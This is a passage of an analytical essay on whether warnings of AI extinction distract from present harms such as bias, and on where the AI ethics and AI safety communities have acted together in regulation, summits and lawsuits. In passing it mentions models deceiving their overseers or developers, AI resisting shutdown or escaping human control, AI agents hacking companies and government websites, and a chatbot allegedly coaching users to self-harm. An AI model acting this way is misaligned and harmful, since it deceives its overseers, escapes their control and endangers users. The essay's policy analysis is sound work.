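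The claim that talk of extinction draws money away from present harms is therefore weak for private donors and unproven for governments and universities. Nobody has yet compiled yearly totals for both fields across all kinds of funders, which would allow a better test.

### Regulation

Swoboda and colleagues test the distraction argument by asking whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. They find little sign of the effect in legislation. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued at the height of the first wave of warnings, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He said the vetoed bill could burden the state's AI companies and overlooked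 dangers from smaller, specialised systems.

Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with extreme dangers, and only one with threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Swoboda and colleagues think it natural for a summit to concentrate on global dangers, as climate summits do. That explains the choice, but prime ministers attend few meetings on AI, and this one could have given more time to present harms.

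These examples show that laws on present harms still appeared, but not how many would have appeared if nobody had talked about extinction. One of the seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Uuk and his co-authors concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing prejudice from a training set may help with bias but do little about existential risk, so a regulator with limited staff might have to choose which problem to work on.

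More specific complaints, such as the one Khlaaf and colleagues made about military targeting, are easier to assess. A rule for the largest models does leave out small targeting systems, but a separate rule could cover those. Talk of extinction has influenced the agenda of some meetings, but there is little evidence that it has stopped laws on present harms.

### Do companies stoke fear to avoid liability?

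An essay in the science magazine Undark asks why AI's creators are themselves raising the alarm, and suggests that warning about a hypothetical danger costs companies much less than repairing the harm they already do. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had earlier described another way companies might benefit. They argued that people who think of a system as a mind with its own intentions may blame it for what it does, although responsibility lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders".

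Swoboda and colleagues doubt that AI companies exaggerate the risk of extinction to distract from present harms. They point out that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and they see no reason why AI companies would do the reverse. But the comparison is weak evidence. A cigarette company that admitted the danger was admitting that the cigarettes already on sale could kill, whereas an AI company can warn about a future system without admitting anything about its present one, and the warning makes its technology sound impressive to investors.

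Their other evidence is better. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted to frighten people would have less reason to do that, although it might still want to choose which risks they feared. Swoboda and colleagues also think fear would be a risky strategy, because an alarmed public may demand immediate regulation. Politicians' reactions to Coxon fit this, with senators as far apart as Bernie Sanders and the Republican Josh Hawley calling for investigations. Representative Ro Khanna wanted a new agency to regulate AI.

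The pause letter called for "liability for AI-caused harm", so it is a poor example of an attempt to avoid liability. The theory also fits employees badly. Coxon gave up his job, and colleagues who wanted a pause were asking for something that could have hurt their employers, both of which were preparing to sell shares to the public. Some of the same people also opposed present harms. Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote in September that he was "worried that AI will kill us all", and in October he resigned and criticised the company's oversight of military AI. Alex Turner, who had worked on existential safety, had left in June over the Pentagon contract.

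The theory fits executives better. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told employees that the company would slow down if its rivals did, and Dario Amodei published a long essay arguing for a slower pace. But the agreement that Amodei and other executives signed at the White House was voluntary. They may have been sincere about the danger and still preferred rules that nobody could enforce.

Coxon offered a less cynical explanation for why people build something they fear, comparing it to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. In his account, each company sees a rival approaching superintelligence, thinks politics won't stop that rival, and concludes that it has to get there first and do it safely. Gebru had blamed effective altruism for a very similar race four years earlier. Coxon fears extinction and Gebru thinks that fear is overblown, but they agree that people who wanted safe AI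 have ended up speeding its development.

Motives can also lead people to ignore warnings. Price gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that its seals might fail in cold weather. NASA's management put the chance of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Price suggests ignoring attacks on a critic's motives unless those motives affect the critic's credibility. An executive's financial interests do affect credibility, but they can't settle whether the danger is real, because academics with no shares in an AI company have given the same warning.

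Some executives probably benefit from talk of extinction and use it to argue for rules that suit them. There is no good evidence that they invented the fear or that such talk is mainly meant to avoid liability.

### Do the two worries help each other?

Several people reply that the choice between addressing present harms and preventing extinction is false, because present harms will grow as AI becomes more powerful. Vox wrote in 2022 that AI systems could do limited damage because they understood little about the world and had little connection to "the levers of power", and that developers were working to change both. Brauner and Chan argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on present problems could also help to prevent extinction.

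The reply is right that present harms grow with a system's reach. A prejudiced system that screens applicants for a whole industry does more harm than one that advises a single employer. Harms grow less reliably with capability. Better prediction would have left the health algorithm about as biased, and it would make risk scores flag fewer people wrongly.

Vox also compared AI with climate change, where scientists who study today's heatwaves don't usually accuse those who study the worst future scenarios of wasting time. But today's heatwaves and future climate disasters have the same main cause, so cutting emissions helps with both. Bias and misalignment share only some of their causes. Requiring developers to test a system before release and report what it does would probably help with both problems. Cleaning a data set would mostly help with bias, and studying how an AI might resist shutdown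 would mostly help with misalignment.

### The complaint in reverse

People in AI safety make a similar distraction argument about ethics work. Vox reported that many of them regarded such work at the top laboratories as "glorified public relations", which let companies avoid embarrassment without changing the direction of AI development. On this view, a company might fix a chatbot's offensive answers, receive praise for acting responsibly, and keep building systems that nobody can control.

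AI ethics researchers have often been sceptical of the leading AI companies. In surveys that Vox cited, most AI ethics experts did not expect these companies to start putting moral and social concerns first. In 2020, Whittaker joked that her joke about AI ethics had to be approved by the public relations department, the lawyers and the Department of Defense. Gebru's departure from Google later that year also suggested that a corporate ethics team had limited freedom to criticise its employer's main product.

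None of this shows that ethics work crowds out safety. If a company's ethics team is weak and short of money, closing it wouldn't free up much for alignment research. The argument would be stronger if fixing visible faults made regulators less likely to ask about hidden ones. Human feedback has sometimes had a similar effect on models, removing open racism while leaving prejudice against a dialect. But safety work can give the same false reassurance. Vox noted that some alignment researchers accused others in their field of making AI more powerful in the name of safety, and Gebru and Torres said nearly the same thing two years later.

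Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted in 2022 that some people working on long-term policy do "ignore, minimize, or just not consider" the immediate harms of AI. This is evidence that some of them neglect present harms, but it doesn't show that they would have worked on those harms without talk of extinction.

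## Have the two communities acted together in policy?

Someone who neglects a problem may still support a law that deals with it. A discrimination lawyer and an alignment researcher who disagree about the risk of extinction might both want AI companies to admit outside auditors, the lawyer to find bias and the researcher to find deception.

### Agreeing on a measure but not on the reason

*Bridging the Gap* (Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas, 2021) bases a proposal for AI policy on this kind of case. It borrows the term "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it to explain how judges with incompatible philosophies can agree on a ruling. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled something similar in the work on human rights after the Second World War, when supporters of opposed ideologies agreed on a list of rights on condition that nobody asked them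 why.

The argument for doing the same with AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments need policies on AI now, and early choices may be hard to reverse.
2. The people who advise them are few, and they lose influence if they attack one another in public.
3. Their disagreements about evidence and moral priorities are real, but many have no bearing on whether a particular policy is good.
4. They are unlikely to settle these disagreements before governments act.
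5. They should therefore find policies that both sides have reason to support, and work for those together while keeping their own reasons.

Protecting public debate from manipulation is one such policy. Deepfakes can already distort an election, so people concerned with present harms have enough reason to support the policy. Those concerned with the long term have a further reason, since a society that cannot agree on basic facts will probably handle more advanced AI badly.

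Stix and Maas admit that these agreements can be brittle, are a stopgap, and may produce agreement only on vague principles. For instance, both communities might persuade a government to pay for 20 independent audits a year. The disagreement they had set aside would then return when somebody had to decide whether the auditors should visit benefits offices or AI laboratories.

Another danger is that one side absorbs the other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see this danger in compartmentalised coexistence, where the two communities divide up the work without discussing how the parts fit together. This lets them present a united front to regulators, but either can claim to share the other's concerns without changing its own priorities. For example, a safety organisation might recruit civil rights groups to support a bill, then give up its clauses on discrimination to win the last few votes.

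Baum had proposed a more ambitious realignment. He noted that presentists and futurists both include "intellectualists", who build AI for the intellectual challenge, and "societalists", who want it to benefit society. He wanted the societalists on both sides to work together to persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do technical research that would make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover both near-term and long-term AI.

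Stix and Maas require allies to share only a policy, while Baum requires them to share a purpose, and the purpose he chose is easy to claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they develop AI for the benefit of humanity, so they would count as societalists along with their harshest critics. Baum also thought it would often help to emphasise near-term AI, because policymakers and AI researchers were more interested in it. A futurist could follow this advice sincerely, or could talk about bias just to get people to listen to concerns about superintelligence.

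### A big tent or a small one

In September 2026, Coxon's announcement that he was leaving Anthropic drew more than 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*, and extinction suddenly became a mainstream subject. Safety campaigners then had to decide whether to build a movement only for people who fear losing control of AI, or a broader one that also welcomes people worried about jobs or their children.

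Narayanan and Kapoor argued in an October essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong, and that they harm the cause of safety. However, they agree with effective altruists that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. A 2019 report from a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare at a cost of $1 to $2 per person a year. Governments never carried out most of the recommendations that at least 11 international panels have made on pandemics since 2009. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about slow damage of the kind Kasirzadeh calls accumulative, such as the decline of journalism as chatbots take readers away from news sites.

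They could therefore join safety campaigners in asking for better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks. They would not call these "AI safety" problems or expect alignment to solve them, because in their view AI amplifies weaknesses that society already has. They also doubt that the public hears about the best-supported dangers. AI agents had hacked real companies over the summer, but the hacks received far less news coverage than Coxon's prediction. If they are right, people with less dramatic concerns may struggle to be heard in a broad coalition.

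Kapoor had already tried to find common ground with people who expect superintelligence soon. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) compares his view with that of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies build superintelligence within a few years. Its recommendations include independent audits, more openness from developers, a ban on letting AI control critical systems on its own, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. These measures are close to what Stix and Maas had in mind, although none is specific to discrimination or wages.

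People in AI safety disagree about how broad their movement should be. An article in Transformer blames the movement's insularity on its reliance on long blog posts and private meetings. Some activists would rather build broad public support, as climate campaigners did, but Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that others object. An alleged threat against OpenAI's San Francisco offices, which the authorities linked to an activist, had shown one of the risks of a mass movement. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, suggests separate groups with separate allies, so that one could work on labour policy while another appealed to people who want tougher policies on crime. A union could then judge its partner by what it did for workers, though the rest of the movement would have no obligation to the union.

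### From Bletchley to Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023, and the subjects have changed a great deal:

| Summit | Main subjects | Place of extreme risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | The most capable models | Three of the four discussions of risk |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks |
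| Paris, February 2025 | AI in the public interest, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Part of one theme out of five |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Skills, inclusion, safety and trust, resilience, science, access to AI resources, economic development | Part of one working group out of seven |

Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter that the organisers had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. In Paris and New Delhi, work and inclusion were part of the main programme, but by then the hosts were also using the summits to attract investment and promote AI, which neither community had asked for. In Paris the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, told delegates that the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". The United States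 and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI.

The summits are thus a poor example of joint action. Present harms and extreme risks were both on the agenda throughout, but the hosts mostly expanded one by cutting back the other. Military AI hardly appeared in the main programmes. In Paris, some countries signed a separate declaration on human control of weapons, and governments have discussed military AI at another series of summits, which began in The Hague in 2023.

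### What the international reports cover

The countries at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which Bengio chairs. Its January 2025 edition, the *International AI Safety Report*, has a section on bias next to its section on loss of control, and others on the labour market, privacy and the concentration of the AI industry. Roytburg and Miller unfairly cite this edition when they write that landmark international reports on AI safety have largely neglected bias and fairness. Their own bibliography lists Deborah Raji, Alondra Nelson and Narayanan among the report's contributors, together with Hinton and Russell.

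The complaint fits the second edition, from February 2026, better than the first. In it, Bengio and his colleagues concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. They kept the section on the labour market but dropped the one on bias. Neither edition has a section on autonomous weapons or military targeting.

Roytburg and Miller make the opposite complaint about UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. They say it is strong on fairness but short on technical solutions, and that it does not deal with long-term catastrophe. But UNESCO's members went beyond fairness by including a chapter on the economy and labour and agreeing that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI.

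### One European law with different duties

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both fundamental rights and "systemic risk", but its rules on each apply to different things.

The law protects fundamental rights mainly through rules on how people use AI. Hiring, credit scoring and welfare decisions count as "high-risk" uses. A public body must assess the effect on fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk system, and an employer must inform the workers concerned. The rules on systemic risk depend instead on how capable a general-purpose model is. The law presumes that a model is capable enough for these rules to apply if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

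A single threshold on computing power could not have served both communities. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that tools for predicting crime or the mistreatment of children mostly use decades-old statistical techniques and a fairly small number of hand-designed input variables, so these tools would fall far below any such threshold.

The two parts of the law overlap because its definition of systemic risk includes serious effects on fundamental rights, but the overlap is weaker in practice. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that sets out how developers can comply. Under it, developers must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider risks to fundamental rights, but have more discretion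 over which of these to pursue.

The timetable has favoured the safety side. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned, but the EU postponed those for high-risk uses such as hiring and welfare from August 2026 to December 2027. One official reason was that technical standards were not ready. Companies had also lobbied for delay, so the postponement can be explained without attributing it to talk of extinction. The law exempts systems used only for military purposes, which leaves Lavender and its successors to humanitarian law.

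### Governments drop one subject, or both

Britain created its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. In February 2025, days after the Paris summit, ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It continued to test whether models could help people make weapons or might escape human control.

The American government went further. In March 2025 Wired reported that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the AI Safety Institute's research partners, and had asked them to reduce "ideological bias" in models. In June the commerce secretary renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

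A government that rejects both communities gives them a reason to work together. The British decision gave safety researchers a reason not to, because they kept a well-funded institute and could have put it at risk by defending work on bias. An incompletely theorised agreement can fail in this way even if nobody changes their mind, when a government gives one partner what it wants and the other nothing.

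### Stopping a law and passing one

The widest alliance of the period formed in 2025, after Republicans in the House of Representatives voted to stop American states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Civil rights groups, unions, children's campaigners and AI safety organisations all objected, as did many Republican state officials. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Its opponents only needed to agree that states should be free to act, without settling what the states should do. They had to keep fighting after December, when President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

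Passing a law has been harder. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women joined an unusual alliance behind the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. A year later he signed a weaker law, SB 53, which left out the vetoed bill's mandatory audits. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report the most serious incidents, and it protects some employees who warn of catastrophe. The first bill's failure may have made SB 53 easier to pass, since companies could accept SB 53 as the milder option.

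### The statement on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support. The introduction gives several reasons for concern, including people's loss of economic value and civil liberties, national security risks and extinction. Signatories could choose among these reasons, as Stix and Maas recommended.

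More than 100,000 people signed, including Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Steve Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice, Prince Harry and several religious leaders. Few of the best-known signatories came from AI ethics. The list of reasons includes work and freedom but not discrimination, and people who think superintelligence is mostly a marketing term have little reason to demand a ban on it.

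The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign either, although several had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Tegmark, the institute's chair, used the superintelligence statement to distinguish two camps in AI safety. One wants its own company or country to build superintelligence first and safely, and the other wants nobody to race. Members of the second camp may have more in common with Gebru, who also blames the race, than with safety researchers at the companies. No government has adopted the proposed ban.

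### An association for both

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is the clearest attempt to give the two communities a common institution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat its launch as a sign that people are already working to connect them. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their study to the association's members, were less satisfied, observing that even its call for papers tends to put safety and ethics into separate tracks. They wanted sessions that require technical and social scientists to write together, with reviewers from both fields.

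So far the association has mainly given researchers a place to meet. Better conferences would help them find one another, but an association that hopes to influence policy also has to take positions. It said nothing in the Pentagon dispute, which suggests that a joint statement is harder to agree on than a shared name.

### Suing to stop development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen; the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; the Irreplaceable Education Fund; and the Alliance for Secure AI.

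The plaintiffs rely on a California law against unfair competition, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they accuse the companies of five such practices, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. They cite as evidence AI agents' attacks on government websites and warnings by the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs say that they had to divert money and staff from other work. They probably say this to show that the companies have injured them, since a court may otherwise decide that they have no right to sue.

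The complaint covers both harm that has already happened and a possible loss of control, but it gives little prominence to AI ethics. The full title of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, but not discrimination or jobs. The plaintiffs include no leading research organisation from either community, such as AI Now or DAIR in AI ethics, or the Future of Life Institute in AI safety.

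The alliance is broader in party politics. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, helped build the conservative Tea Party movement. In Liron Shapira's interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?*, Steinhauser and his wife Randan described their efforts to recruit Republicans, parents and religious leaders. Shapira doubted that gradual legislation and protests against data centres would work quickly enough. The Steinhausers replied that such campaigns build the coalition that could eventually regulate superintelligence.

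No court had ruled on the non-profits' claims by mid-November. State governments have brought cases that join the two sets of concerns more closely, citing alleged harm to users in support of limits on future systems. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values.

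Florida had sued over similar harms in June. In September it asked the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge has not ruled on the request, and the pause may have had other causes, but the pause is a more concrete result than the statement on superintelligence has produced.

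### Measures that both can support

Several measures would help people in both communities, provided that lawmakers write them broadly enough:

| Measure | Use against present harms | Use against catastrophe | What the two sides may dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Find out who loses jobs or benefits | Find out whether a model deceives its overseers | Which systems to examine first |
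| Incident reports | Reveal a repeated error | Reveal a near miss | What counts as an incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Let staff report discrimination | Let staff report hidden dangers | Which warnings to protect |
| Liability | Compensate victims | Make developers more careful | How to deal with damage nobody can pay for |

Both communities can ask for "incident reporting" and get a law that is useful to only one of them, depending on how the law defines an incident. Under the European law, a "serious incident" includes a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. A benefits system that discriminated against thousands of claimants could qualify. California's SB 53 mainly covers deaths or injuries after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive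 their developers in dangerous ways. It defines a catastrophic risk as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Michigan's false fraud accusations would not have been reportable under SB 53.

The same is true of whistleblowers. SB 53 protects an employee who finds that a model might help to make a biological weapon, but one who finds that it rejects disabled job applicants has to rely on other laws. Safety campaigners would lose little if the law covered both cases, and workers' organisations would have a reason to defend it later.

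Liability works better for ordinary harm than for the largest disasters. If a company with $2 trillion in assets has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $20 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $20 billion. But the company can't pay more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $2 billion, and it has too little reason to spend money on prevention. Insurance may not solve this problem. Narayanan and Kapoor note that Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed cyberattacks, because the losses could be far more than insurers can absorb. People who fear extinction therefore have good reason to support both liability and rules that apply before any damage occurs.

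### Measures that divide them

Limits on open models are harder to agree on. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. This worries people who fear that criminals will use AI to make weapons. But outsiders need access to weights for some of the research that AI ethics depends on. Christian and colleagues needed open weights to find bias in reward models, and Karvonen and Marks needed them to remove hiring bias from language models. Restrictions would also leave more power with the companies that keep their models closed.

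A compromise might give approved researchers access to closed models so they could study bias, but companies or officials would decide who counts as a researcher. It would not help a small firm that wants to build its own product.

Licensing would require a developer to get a government's permission before training or releasing a very capable model. Safety campaigners like it because it applies before any harm is done. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, summarises their view as being that drastic measures to control superintelligence will make things worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. Large companies can also handle the paperwork more easily than smaller rivals, which fits Gebru's warning about regulatory capture.

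Yet many people in AI ethics also want some companies to need permission. In 2023 AI Now and two other organisations proposed that developers should have to prove their systems are not harmful, instead of leaving the public to prove that they are. Raji and colleagues similarly thought that a product that doesn't work should not be on the market. They care about what a system does to people, so they would start with software that screens tenants or diagnoses patients, however small the model. A licence based on computing power would not cover that software, while a licence based on use might not cover a dangerous model until somebody had built it. The two could coexist, as they nearly do in Europe, but each would need its own inspectors.
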